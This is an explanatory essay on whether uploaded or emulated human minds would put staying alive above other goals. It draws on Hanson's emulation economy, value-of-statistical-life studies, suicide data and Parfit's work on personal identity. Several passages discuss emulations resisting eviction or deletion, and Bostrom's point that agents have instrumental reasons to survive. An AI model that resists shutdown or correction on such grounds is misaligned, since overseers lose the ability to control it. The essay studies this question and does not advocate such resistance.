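# Would emulated or uploaded human minds put staying alive above their other goals?

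## What emulated minds are and why their wish to live is disputed

A whole brain emulation, or upload, would be a computer program that models a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Engineers would scan the brain, record its cells and the connections between them, and run a model of them on a computer. The program could remember the scanned person's childhood, and it could talk and work through a robotic or virtual body. Emulations have long been common in science fiction, and since the 1990s a few economists and philosophers have asked how a society of such minds would live. Because emulations are software, whoever controls the hardware could copy them and delete the copies. Some of these writers expect emulations to accept deletion as part of ordinary work. Others think that anything with human motives would want to go on living and would resist.

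### A program with a person's motives

An emulation differs from a good imitation in how it produces its behavior. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal chain of causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write new pages in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. Much the same should hold for a wish to live. A diary model might plead to stay switched on because the diarist once wrote such things, while an emulation, if it pleaded, would do so for the reasons the person had.

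This is the main reason to expect emulations to start out with human motives. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares uploading to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer who knows the language can port code without understanding what it does. Similarly, the engineers would need good models of small parts, such as nerve cells and the synapses that join them, but no theory of how a brain produces ambition or fear. They would copy both without knowing where in the brain they arise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, likewise lists inheritance from the scanned person as one way to predict what a digital mind will want, though he warns that uploading or later enhancement could easily corrupt the goals.

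That warning deserves some weight, because current brain models leave out much of what moves an animal to act. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walks toward food, stops to groom itself and then eats, directed by a model of about 140,000 fly neurons. Posts on social media called it an uploaded fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists internal state, learning and hormonal change as largely missing, which means the fly eats without ever having been hungry. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the walking and grooming are routines in the body model, which the brain model only switches on. A human model with similar gaps might hold a conversation but have no fear of death. Hanson expects that emulations that are almost right, but have faulty hormonal regulation of emotion, for instance,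 would mostly go mad or attempt suicide. The debate concerns emulations good enough to avoid such failures and hold a job. Predicting how they would act doesn't require settling whether they would feel anything.

Nobody is close to building an emulated human mind. The largest brain map to date, published in September 2026 and described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest human sample imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of the brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the likely wait at a few decades. A new Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), has five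 years of data collection planned. Since no one has ever observed an emulated human facing deletion, every claim about what one would want is inferred from living people, other animals, past societies or economic theory.

### What copying, saving and speed would allow

An emulation's new abilities all come from its being data. An operator could copy the state of the running brain model to a second machine, creating two identical minds that would diverge as their experiences differed. The operator could also store the state as a template and start any number of copies from it later. All the copies that descend from one scanned person make up a lineage. Emulations could travel over a network and, depending on the hardware, run faster or slower than a biological brain. Hanson considers an emulation with a body seven millimeters tall and a brain that runs about 260 times faster than ours. It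 would experience almost eleven days in one hour of clock time, so even a copy started for a one-hour job would have time to form plans and attachments.

With these abilities, "switching off" could mean several things. Suppose a template was saved at nine in the morning, and a copy started from it works until noon. If the operator halts the copy and keeps its noon state on disk, the copy is only paused, and could resume a year later without noticing the gap. If the operator erases the noon state but keeps the template, three hours of experience are lost, though a new copy could start again from nine o'clock. If the operator also erases the template and every other copy, the whole lineage is gone. The phrase "ending a copy" applies whenever nobody will ever continue the experiences the copy has had since it branched off. It leaves open whether that is a death.

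### Copies, wages and eviction

Most of the debate assumes an economy that Hanson described in 1994, using the example of an emulated contract lawyer. She has no particular wish for more people like herself, but someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She might reasonably agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living and the copy can earn a lawyer's wage. The copy could even start life owing a loan for its own hardware, as long as its wage covered the repayments. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until so many lawyers compete for work that the wage falls to the least she would accept for a copy. Even if most emulated lawyers refuse to be copied on these terms, a few who agree are enough to lower the wage for everyone, provided nobody stops them.

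In an invented example, 1,000 human lawyers each handle 100 contracts a year at $1,200 per contract, earning $120,000. An emulated lawyer works at the same pace, and her hardware and power cost $20,000 a year. She thinks a copy's life is worth having at a wage of $30,000, which leaves $10,000 for comforts. If clients always spend a total of $120 million a year on contracts, the market supports 4,000 lawyers at that wage, and she makes copies until it is full. Then a second emulated lawyer enters who will work for just her running costs. Her copies raise the number of lawyers to 6,000 and lower the wage to $20,000, which is a subsistence wage in the strict sense because it covers only hardware and power.

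Suppose a better-trained lineage now arrives whose members finish 110 contracts in the time the others need for 100. Competition among the newcomers lowers the price of a contract from $200 to about $182, where they just cover their costs. The older copies still finish 100, so they earn about $18,200 against running costs of $20,000 and cannot pay for their hardware unless they have savings or another trade. The hardware's owner then evicts them by halting them. In this economy, a modest improvement in another lineage's training is enough to cause an eviction. Rising hardware rents could also cause one. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes emulations bidding up the rent of computers while wages fall, until the two meet.

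This outcome depends on many conditions. Governments might restrict copying. Caspar Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, draws heavily on Hanson's forecasts but tentatively expects more regulation than Hanson does. Emulations that owned capital could live on the returns. A subsistence wage also doesn't have to mean squalor. Hanson told Michael Cerullo, in *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book*, that emulations would mostly live in splendid virtual surroundings, free of hunger and pain, and on The Jim Rutt Show he compared their wages to what humans have typically earned through most of history. But these workers would have no reserves, so even a comfortable emulation could face eviction after one bad year.

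Copies might also be deleted without anyone running short of money. People work far better at some hours than at others, and Shulman describes how an employer could exploit this. The employer saves an emulation at its most rested and alert, starts a copy from that state for each short task, deletes the copy when the task is done, and gives the hardware to the next fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs of under an hour. Cerullo notes that Hanson calls such a short-lived copy a "spur". Unlike an evicted copy, which had expected to carry on, a spur can know from its first moment when it will stop.

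### Ways of wanting to live

Suppose a spur, a copy of an emulated mind made for a short task, has finished drafting a contract and will be deleted in five minutes. It might have a drive to survive, felt as a dread that it inherited with the rest of the scanned brain and that no argument fully removes. It might calmly judge that its continued existence is worth having for its own sake, in which case survival is one of its final values. Or it might want to live through the afternoon for the sake of something else, such as keeping a promise to a friend, in which case survival has instrumental value. Most people presumably want to live in all three ways at once and seldom need to tell them apart.

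Bostrom, writing about artificial agents in general, observes that those with human-like motives often seem to place some final value on their own survival, though a designer could build an agent that placed none on it. Even that agent would usually have an instrumental reason to survive, because surviving would let it keep working toward its goals. He avoids the word "drive" for such reasons because it suggests a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. People have excellent reasons to file their tax returns, for example, without feeling any urge to do it.

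Copying weakens some of these motives more than others. Bostrom also notes that software able to copy itself exactly may have little instrumental reason to preserve any one copy. If another copy will keep the promise to the friend, the spur loses that reason for wanting the afternoon, but its dread remains, as does any value it places on its own existence. An emulation might therefore agree that nothing important depends on its continuing and still strongly want to continue.

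A wish to live can be very strong without outranking every other goal. An emulation with a strong wish might demand a fortune before it accepted a one-in-a-thousand risk of being ended, but accept the same risk for nothing to save a friend. If survival outranked every other goal, the emulation would refuse in both cases. It would always choose the option with the best chance of staying alive, and would consult its other goals only to break ties. The claim that emulations would put life above everything requires this much more demanding kind of wish. A wish of ordinary human strength could be enough to make copies resist eviction, but it would not commit them to resisting no matter what they had to give up.

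What the emulation wants to preserve also matters. One that cared only about the survival of its lineage could put that above every other goal and still accept the end of a single copy without resisting. The contract lawyer's question of whether a copy's life would be worth starting is also separate from whether the copy will mind its life ending. She could decide on a copy's behalf that its life is worth starting, and the copy could later mind very much that it has to end.

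### How the debate developed

Hanson's essay appeared in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994. The dispute over deletion developed in November 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Shulman published "'Evicting' brain emulations" there on November 23, according to the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, and Hanson replied the next day. In 2010, Shulman published a paper on superorganisms, his term for groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Bostrom discussed an economy of digital minds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and an online reading group devoted a session, *Superintelligence 18*, to the subject. Hanson's book on emulations, *The Age of Em*, came out in June 2016.

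These writers disagree about several questions, and answering one does not settle the others. How much do people actually give up to stay alive, and does survival outrank their other goals even now? Is ending a copy a death if a near-identical copy carries on? If a copy's predecessor agreed, before the copy existed, that the copy would be ended, would the copy still accept that? Would competition favor lineages whose members accept being ended, and how quickly? Would copies give up their lives for one another, as soldiers and social insects sometimes do? And if copies still wanted to live despite all this, could employers and hardware owners override that wish?

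## What people give up to stay alive

An emulation would start out with a particular person's motives, so we can look to the behavior of living people for evidence of its attitude to death. Economists have studied what people will give up to avoid death for decades, because governments have to decide how much to spend on safer roads and workplaces. Most of their evidence concerns small risks and sums of money. There is less evidence about how much misery people will bear to go on living, though that may matter more for emulations on subsistence wages, which would have very little money to spend on staying alive.

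### The price of a small risk

The usual measure is the value of a statistical life. Economists take the money a person requires to accept a small extra risk of death, and divide it by that risk:

value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk

The same calculation works in reverse, using the money a person would pay to reduce a risk. Trottenberg and Rivkin (2013), in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, describe someone who would pay $1,000 to lower her chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Dividing $1,000 by 1/10,000 gives $10 million, the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people like her each paid $1,000, they would spend $10 million and could expect one fewer death. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows whose it is. Her willingness to pay $1,000 for a slightly lower risk doesn't mean she would agree to die for $10 million.

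Someone who ranked survival above every other goal would refuse any payment for a lower chance of survival. If people accept any finite amount, that is evidence against their ranking survival this way, and the amount gives some idea of how strongly they want to live.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. At that rate, a typical American would want about $1,420 to accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying. The figure is based on a value of $9.1 million for 2012, which Trottenberg and Rivkin took from studies of wages. In such studies, researchers compare the pay in safer and more dangerous jobs, adjust for other differences between the jobs and the workers, and treat the remaining difference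 in pay as payment for the risk. Trottenberg and Rivkin found fifteen such studies that used a complete count of American workplace deaths. They averaged nine of them, whose results ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million, and excluded two others as implausibly high, including one of $36 million. The method assumes that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are. Many probably don't, so it is better to treat the figure as "around ten million" than as exactly $14.2 million.

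### Soldiers and travelers

Soldiers accept much less money for risking their lives. In *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life*, Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues (2021) studied about 430,000 US Army soldiers who finished their first term between 2002 and 2010 and had to decide whether to re-enlist. The army set re-enlistment bonuses centrally and changed them at irregular intervals, so a combat engineer re-enlisting for four years might get nothing or as much as $18,600, depending on the timing. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also made some jobs far more dangerous than others. An infantryman's chance of dying over a four-year term rose from 3.5 in 1,000 in 2002 to 24.6 in 1,000 in 2007, while a vehicle mechanic's rose from 2.0 to 4.9 in 1,000.

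An extra $1,000 in bonus pay raised soldiers' re-enlistment rate by about 0.46 percentage points, and one more expected death per 1,000 soldiers lowered it by about 0.26 points. So about $565 offset an extra one-in-1,000 risk of death, implying a value of about $565,000 per statistical life. In most of Greenberg and colleagues' models, the average value was between $500,000 and $900,000, less than a tenth of the usual civilian figure. The full wartime rise in risk, from about 2 to about 9 deaths per 1,000 soldiers, lowered the re-enlistment rate by at most two percentage points, at a time when about 45 percent of soldiers were re-enlisting.

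These soldiers had volunteered for the army, and Greenberg and colleagues can't fully separate a soldier's dislike of danger from an appetite for action. Some presumably stayed for the sake of their comrades, which is a different reason for risking death. The valuations also varied widely within the army. At a risk of 8 in 1,000, men in noncombat jobs valued a statistical life at about $2.8 million, and men in combat jobs at about $370,000. Such differences average out among eight billion people but might not among emulations, since one scanned person could be the source of millions of copies, all starting with that person's attitude to danger.

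People who haven't chosen a dangerous career can also accept low prices for risking their lives. Sierra Leone's international airport is across a wide estuary from the capital, Freetown, so air travelers have to cross the water. León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, used this as a natural test. The ferry cost $2 and took about 100 minutes, including a bus ride at the far end. The water taxi cost $40 and took about 45 minutes. A helicopter took 12 minutes and cost more than either. León and Miguel used accident records to estimate the risk of death per 100,000 trips at 4.43 on the ferry, 2.55 on the water taxi and 18.41 on the helicopter.

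For a traveler who earns $29.90 an hour, the average among the Africans in the survey, the water taxi costs $38 more than the ferry but saves 55 minutes, worth about $27 to her. She would therefore in effect pay about $11 to avoid a 1.88 in 100,000 risk of death. If she finds the two boats equally appealing, she values a statistical life at a little under $600,000.

León and Miguel collected details of 1,793 crossings from 561 travelers and fitted a model that also allowed for comfort, noise and crowding. They estimated the value of a statistical life at $577,000 for African travelers and $924,000 for everyone else, both with wide margins of error. A more serious problem is that 60 percent of travelers believed the ferry was the safest option, although the water taxi had the best safety record. A passenger who takes the ferry because she thinks it is both cheap and safe hasn't traded any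 safety for money, but the model treats her as if she had.

### What a lower price among the poor means

The African travelers were not poor, but they earned less than the others. León and Miguel attribute about a third of the gap between the two groups to differences in earnings, fatalistic attitudes and how long people expected to live, though the last mattered little. Economists measure the link with income as an elasticity, the percentage change in the value of a statistical life that goes with a one percent change in income. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) reviewed surveys that asked people what they would pay for safety and found an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

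Suppose a person who earns $50,000 a year has a value of statistical life of $10 million, or 200 years' pay. If the income elasticity of that value is 1.0, someone who earns $5,000 has a value of $1 million, also 200 years' pay. If the elasticity is 0.55, the poorer person's value is about $2.8 million, or more than 500 years' pay, so they give up a larger share of their income to stay safe. Above 1.0, they give up a smaller share. In *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life*, an early version of their airport paper, León and Miguel (2013) reported an elasticity of 1.77, which would make the poorer person's value only $170,000, or 34 years' pay. After a new survey, they reported an elasticity below one in the later version. Because the estimate changed this much with one round of new data, it isn't a safe basis for predicting the behavior of minds much poorer than anyone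 in the sample.

The poorest people can put a very low dollar value on preventing a death. León and Miguel cite research on how far rural Kenyans would walk to reach cleaner water, which implied that they would pay less than $1,000 to prevent a child's death from diarrhea. Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, points out that the poor need each dollar more, so the same sum is a larger sacrifice for them. A low figure can therefore reflect how much they need the money, and it would be wrong to read it as indifference to children's lives.

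The difficulty is greater for emulations earning a subsistence wage, because money would buy them survival directly. Suppose an emulation costs $20,000 a year to run and expects to run for another fifty years. An employer offers it $1,000 to take on an extra one-in-1,000 risk of destruction. The risk shortens its expected running time by a thousandth of fifty years, or about 18 days, and the $1,000 pays for about 18 days of hardware. If extra savings would extend its life, for instance by carrying it through a year without work, the gain offsets the loss. The emulation's value of a statistical life is then $1 million, a small fraction of the American figure, even though in this example it cares only about how long it will run.

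People on the edge of hunger sometimes risk their lives at dangerous work for money they need to eat. At ordinary American incomes, accepting a finite price for a risk of death is good evidence that people want other things besides survival. An emulation with no savings might accept a low price for either reason, and an observer who knew only the price couldn't tell which. The observer would have to see whether it spent its first spare dollars on comforts or on a reserve against eviction.

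### From a small risk to certain death

Soldiers and ferry passengers can expect to survive, whereas a spur nearing the end of its task knows that it will stop. In *Trying to value a life*, Broome (1978) argues against pricing deaths and denies that one can reason from cases of risk to cases of certain death. He asks the reader to imagine a person who is to die immediately and can leave nothing to anyone. No finite sum could compensate her, simply because money is no use to her when she is dead.

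Governments avoid this result by paying people for the risk before anyone knows who will die, and Broome thinks this takes advantage of people's ignorance. In one of his examples, a computer has listed the people a project will kill, and the list is in a sealed box. If officials open the box, those people will refuse every offer, and the project will fail the test of whether its gainers can compensate its losers. If the box stays shut, everyone accepts a modest payment for a small risk, the project goes ahead, and the same people die. An emulation that accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of being the copy its owner deletes is also choosing without knowing who will die. The payment it accepts is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it learned that it was the copy to be deleted.

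Broome argues that a person who would refuse to sell her life at any price does not necessarily put survival above everything money can buy. Perhaps no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, he suggests, but nobody would conclude that fine weather is infinitely valuable. Roses are a poor way to compensate for large losses, and so is money when the loss is a life.

His 2022 lecture explains why the compensation grows without limit as the risk of death approaches certainty, and a simple example illustrates this. Suppose being alive is worth $10 million to someone, every extra dollar is worth the same to her while she lives, and money is worthless to her once she is dead. She is offered a payment *c* to accept a risk of death *p*. With probability 1 − *p*, she survives and has both her life and the payment. The smallest payment she will accept makes (1 − *p*) × ($10 million + *c*)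 equal to the $10 million she has without the deal, so *c* is $10 million × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

| Risk of death | Payment if price rose in step with risk | Payment she actually requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $10 million |
| 9 in 10 | $9 million | $90 million |
| 99 in 100 | $9.9 million | $990 million |
| Certain | $10 million | No sum is enough |

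Her life is worth the same amount to her in every row. The payments grow only because she becomes less likely to live to spend them. She would refuse any fee for certain death, but she might still give up her life for something she valued more, as long as its value to her didn't depend on her being there to enjoy it. People do sometimes accept certain death for the sake of others. That is hard to explain if survival outranks every other goal, but easy to explain if people refuse money for certain death only because they couldn't spend it.

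Broome's objection doesn't defeat the case against strict priority, but it undermines any attempt to calculate how hard a copy would resist. The army data suggest that the problem may begin well before death is certain. In the algebra above, a risk of 24 in 1,000 raises the price of further risk by only about 5 percent. Greenberg and colleagues estimate that among men in combat jobs the price rose roughly elevenfold, from $180,000 at a risk of 1 in 1,000 to $2.02 million at 24 in 1,000. Some of that increase may come from their method, because they required a fitted curve on which the price never falls as risk grows, and only about 2 percent of the combat soldiers faced risks as high as 24 in 1,000. But if people's reluctance does rise this fast, prices taken from everyday risks would badly understate how strongly an emulation would react to a likely ending.

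Broome assumes that the victim can leave nothing behind, but an emulated copy could ask its employer to pay the rest of its lineage. If it cared about those other copies as people care about their children, the money would keep its value after the copy was gone, and the copy might accept payment even for an ending that was certain.

### Unhappy minds that love life

People give up comfort as well as money to stay alive, and comfort may be the more important sacrifice for emulations on subsistence wages. Hanson predicted in his 1994 essay that most uploads would soon come to value life even when it was hard or short, because those who did would make more copies of themselves. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought this could be catastrophic. The uploads might be miserable and still love life, in which case the economy would produce enormous numbers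 of them, and a great many would die wanting to live.

Hanson replied in an online discussion that Armstrong sounded like someone who thought the typical human in history had led a life not worth living, and that it would have been better if those people had never existed. Most of our ancestors were poor, often hungry and likely to die young. Hanson reasoned that if Armstrong was glad to be alive, he must consider people like himself a rare exception. Hanson also doubted that so much death would mean much fear. He argued that any competitive world contains a great deal of death when viewed on a large enough scale, but how often individuals feel terror depends on their psychology and how they think about what is happening to them.

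Armstrong replied that he would rather have better lives than more of them. He was happy for the future to be strange, but said he would accept a world without himself or any copy of himself if that were necessary to avoid the one Hanson described. He didn't think he needed to judge the ancestors, because a moral view must guide choices about the future, and nobody can choose whether the past happened. When another participant pressed Hanson to compare his scenario with life today, Hanson said that adding trillions of emulations with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway sounded good to him.

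Much of this is a disagreement about values, which no survey could settle. Both men expect emulations to keep wanting to live in conditions that a comfortable person today would find grim. But they disagree about whether that wish would be a sign that the emulations' lives were good. Hanson's appeal to history bears on both points, because he assumes that people in hardship usually wanted to live and were right to.

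### Suicide in slavery and poverty

Millions of people lived for decades under slavery with some opportunity to end their lives, and the great majority did not, which suggests that people want to live even when life is not pleasant. The US census of 1850 counted suicides among enslaved people at roughly a third of the rate among white people. The true rate was almost certainly higher, since census takers depended on slaveholders for the information, and slaveholders had little reason to investigate a drowning or advertise a suicide. Some captives on slave ships tried to kill themselves. Captains hung nets along the sides to catch those who jumped overboard, and crews force-fed those who refused to eat, so a low count can partly reflect how hard captors worked to keep people alive.

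Evidence from poor countries today is similar. The World Health Organization estimated that the suicide rate in 2019 was 9.9 per 100,000 people in low-income countries, slightly below the 10.9 in high-income countries. Many poor countries record deaths unreliably, so their true rate may not be lower, but nothing suggests that people kill themselves in large numbers at incomes an American would find unbearable.

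Hardship does seem to drive some people to suicide. The economists Cornelius Christian, Lukas Hensel and Christopher Roth reported in 2019 that a program of cash payments to poor households in Indonesia lowered suicides by about 18 percent. This is a large effect on a rare event, which suggests that misery overcomes the wish to live in only a small minority of people.

Human suicide rates probably overstate how firmly emulations would hold on to an unpleasant life, though nobody knows by how much. A low suicide rate shows that most people did not end their lives, but not that they weighed survival against comfort and chose survival. Suicide is frightening and usually painful, many religions forbid it, and it devastates the people left behind. An emulation might face few of these obstacles. It could ask for a painless halt at the end of the working day, if its owner allowed this, and another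 copy could look after its friends. Some emulations might then choose to stop in conditions where the people they came from would have carried on.

### Contentment without a body

Outsiders may also misjudge which lives are unpleasant. Locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralyzed, often able to communicate only by moving the eyes. Most healthy people imagine it as close to the worst thing that could happen to them. For a survey published in 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues invited 168 members of the French association for people with the condition, and 65 gave usable answers about their quality of life. Of these, 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Only 7 percent of patients said they wished for euthanasia, and those who had lived with the condition longer tended to be happier.

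These numbers support Hanson's view. If most of these patients can be content with almost no movement or speech, a comfortable person's horror at the idea of running as software on a subsistence wage is weak evidence that the emulation would be miserable. But the sample is clearly biased, because the survey could not reach patients who had died or had never joined the association, and the most depressed members may not have replied. The respondents also had families and professional carers, which is rather different from working long hours to pay for one's own hardware.

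A result from the same study that has received less attention than the happy majority is that 58 percent of the patients said they would not want to be resuscitated after a cardiac arrest. Only 28 percent had called themselves unhappy, so many of those who declined must have been fairly content. They did not want to die now, but they also didn't want others to keep them alive no matter what. An emulated mind with that attitude might enjoy its work and have no wish to stop, yet not mind if its hardware failed overnight.

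### Wanting and liking

Neuroscience gives a reason to expect that wanting something and enjoying it can occur separately. Since the 1980s Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues have argued that the brain produces the two through partly separate mechanisms. They call the pull that makes an animal pursue something "wanting", and the pleasure it gets from having it "liking". They measured liking in rats by how the animals licked their lips when they tasted something sweet, as human babies also do.

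In one set of experiments, researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved beside a full dish. But when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as before, so they still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it. In later work, mice bred to have unusually high levels of dopamine ran faster toward a sweet reward and were harder to distract on the way, but gave no sign of enjoying it more. Addicts often describe something similar, a craving that grows while the pleasure fades.

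Nobody has shown that the wish to stay alive works like a rat's appetite for sugar. It draws on fear, plans and attachments to other people, and a person can hold it as a considered judgment. But the experiments make Armstrong's unhappy, life-loving uploads a coherent possibility. An emulation would inherit whatever mechanisms make people cling to life, and those might keep working even when there was very little to enjoy.

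Hanson accepts the distinction. In *Is Life Worth Living?*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he says that someone could want to keep living even if their life is full of pain, because the alternative is nothing at all, rather than pleasure. Callard thinks this wish might simply be a bias. She says people stay in miserable marriages and jobs because they can't imagine leaving, and she calls our attachment to life the "mega status quo bias". Hanson replies that people also leave marriages too soon, and that research on such biases finds them in both directions. He says that if people are terrified of dying, the most obvious explanation is that they don't want to die.

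He is surely right about that, and it may be all that matters for predicting what emulations would do. A copy whose attachment to life is a bias will resist deletion as stubbornly as one with good reasons to live. Callard's objection weakens a further inference, that a life is good because the person living it wants to go on. She proposes a different test, whether people choose to create new lives, since nobody can already be attached to a life that hasn't begun. One participant in the discussion between Armstrong and Hanson, a translator in her fifties with a husband and a cat she loved, answered a version of this test. She said that if someone proposed making another one of her to live the life she had lived so far, she would ask why on earth anyone would want to. Yet she had no intention of dying and was looking forward to a holiday.

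Emulations could take Callard's test literally by deciding whether to start another copy that would live just as they did. The first few emulations' answers might be informative. But the ones who said yes would soon outnumber the ones who said no, whatever their lives were like, and eventually nearly every emulation would be descended from someone who had said yes.

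## Whether ending a copy counts as death

An emulation that put survival above everything else might still let its owner delete it if it believed that it would survive in another copy. It might think of itself as a character and a set of memories that several machines could run at once, in which case it would consider the loss of one copy minor. But if it thought of itself as whoever was running on this particular machine, it would expect deletion to kill it even if other copies survived, just as a person can die while their twin lives on. Philosophers have argued for decades over which of these beliefs is correct. To predict what emulations would do, we need to know which one they would hold and whether it would still reassure them minutes before deletion.

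### The forgotten party

In "What Is Em Death?", a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines an emulation that makes a copy meant to last only a year. The copy might be sad when the year ended, since its detailed memories of that year would vanish. But it would usually expect to go on existing through other copies, so it would consider this far less harmful than what we call death, which Hanson describes as "the end of anyone who remembers our life in some detail".

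In his 2017 talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares a short-lived copy to someone who takes a drug at the start of a party and will never remember the party. Toward the end of the evening, this person could think that he is about to die, because whoever wakes up tomorrow won't remember any of it. Or he could think that he will go on tomorrow and simply won't remember tonight. The copy can likewise see itself as a new creature with a horribly short life, or as part of a larger creature that won't remember this part.

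Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. When an owner ends a short-lived copy, the only memories that disappear are those the copy has formed since it branched off. Other copies keep everything earlier.
2. Losing a short stretch of recent memory is like forgetting a party, which people don't regard as dying.
3. Death is so much worse because it leaves nobody who remembers the life.
4. The end of a short-lived copy is therefore a small loss, and not a death.

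Much of the work in the economy Hanson describes depends on this conclusion. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects spurs to do most of the work, often in tasks that feel an hour long, because they cut costs by a factor of two or three. A typical spur starts at the beginning of a workday and has either retired or stopped for good by the end of it. The emulations who make spurs think of the ones who stop as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. In the 2017 talk, he describes an emulated plumber who is copied a thousand times each day, with each copy doing a two-hour job. Only one copy continues to the next day, so after twenty years the plumber remembers working just two hours a day.

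The claim about forgetting has some support from medicine. Doctors often give patients midazolam, a sedative that stops them from forming new memories, before procedures such as colonoscopies. Some patients stay awake enough to answer questions or complain of pain, and afterwards remember nothing. Millions of people have agreed to this, and hardly any seem to think that someone dies when the drug wears off.

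But the patient and the partygoer both go on living afterward. The nearest equivalent for an emulation would be to halt a copy at noon and restart it from its nine o'clock template. Whoever wakes up has lost a morning, just as the partygoer has lost an evening. In Hanson's usual case, the original has been running on another machine, and the spur stops. The spur loses its plans for the afternoon as well as its memories of the morning. It may have thought of a better way to draft the contract, or wanted to apologize to someone. The partygoer keeps his future, but the spur does only if the original's future counts as its own.

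Hanson predicts that emulations will see themselves as parts of a larger creature "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along." He doesn't claim to have settled whether ending a copy counts as death. Someone could reject every step of the argument and still accept his prediction, as long as minds can adopt a view of themselves because it is convenient.

### Parfit's branch line

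The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known defense of a view like Hanson's in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect a person now with someone later. Usually only one later person is connected to us in this way, so we don't have to ask whether we care about the connection or about being that very person. Parfit thought we should care about the connection, and that it could hold between one person today and two people tomorrow.

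Parfit tests this with his branch-line case. He imagines that he regularly travels to Mars by a machine that records the state of all his cells, destroys his body, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. One day he uses a new scanner that leaves his body intact, and he can talk to his replica on Mars over a video link. Then he learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. The replica, who loves his wife, promises to take his place, look after his children, and finish the book he is writing.

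Most people would take little comfort from this. Parfit argues that the man's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, though he admits that they seem almost as bad as ordinary death. He reasons that if the scanner had destroyed the man's body at once, as the old one did, the man would have had everything that matters in survival, and it would be strange if living a few extra days turned this into a catastrophe.

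The case is close to that of a spur, even in the awkward detail that the replica will never remember the days the original has lived since the scan. The replica is fully continuous only with the man who stepped into the scanner. Parfit compares this with taking some sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the last part of it. During that part, he was on a branch line of his own, with no later self who would recall what he was thinking, and it hadn't felt like dying. Hanson made essentially the same comparison more than thirty years later with his example of the party.

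Some people find it easy to hold this view about themselves. In *what counts as death*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says he would be fine with someone vaporizing him and creating a copy elsewhere, which he would think of as teleporting. If there were several copies, he would care about them all as he now cares about his future selves. But he is considering the copying before it happens. A spur with five minutes left has to feel this way about a copy that has already spent the morning doing something else.

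### A copy elsewhere as someone else

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, thinks all this is sophistry. In a November 2009 post on Econlib, he describes an argument he had with Hanson. Caplan asked whether Hanson would really say he was still alive if someone uploaded him and then blew off his biological head with a shotgun. Hanson replied that he would say, "I just got smaller." Caplan thought it was obvious that the upload would only be a simulation, and no more an extension of Hanson's life than his writings are.

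Many of Hanson's readers thought a short-lived copy wouldn't want to die, even if another version of it lived on. One asked Hanson to imagine learning that he was the clone, that he had outlived his usefulness, and that someone would euthanize him in a week. The reader thought it would be little comfort that the original Hanson was still alive somewhere. Another said he still wouldn't want to die even if his future self traveled back in time to meet him, which would make his survival in some form certain. A reader of Caplan's post imagined a mad scientist who plans to kill him and replace him with a clone that has all his memories, and thought the impostor would make his death worse.

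*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) gives a more careful version of this thought. The philosopher Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed the twin, Chalmers would survive, and if someone killed Chalmers, he would die, though the twin's survival might be some consolation. So having the same organization as someone is not enough to be that person. He finds strong arguments both for and against the view that he would survive uploading that destroyed his brain. He leans toward thinking he would, but says he would hesitate before going through with it.

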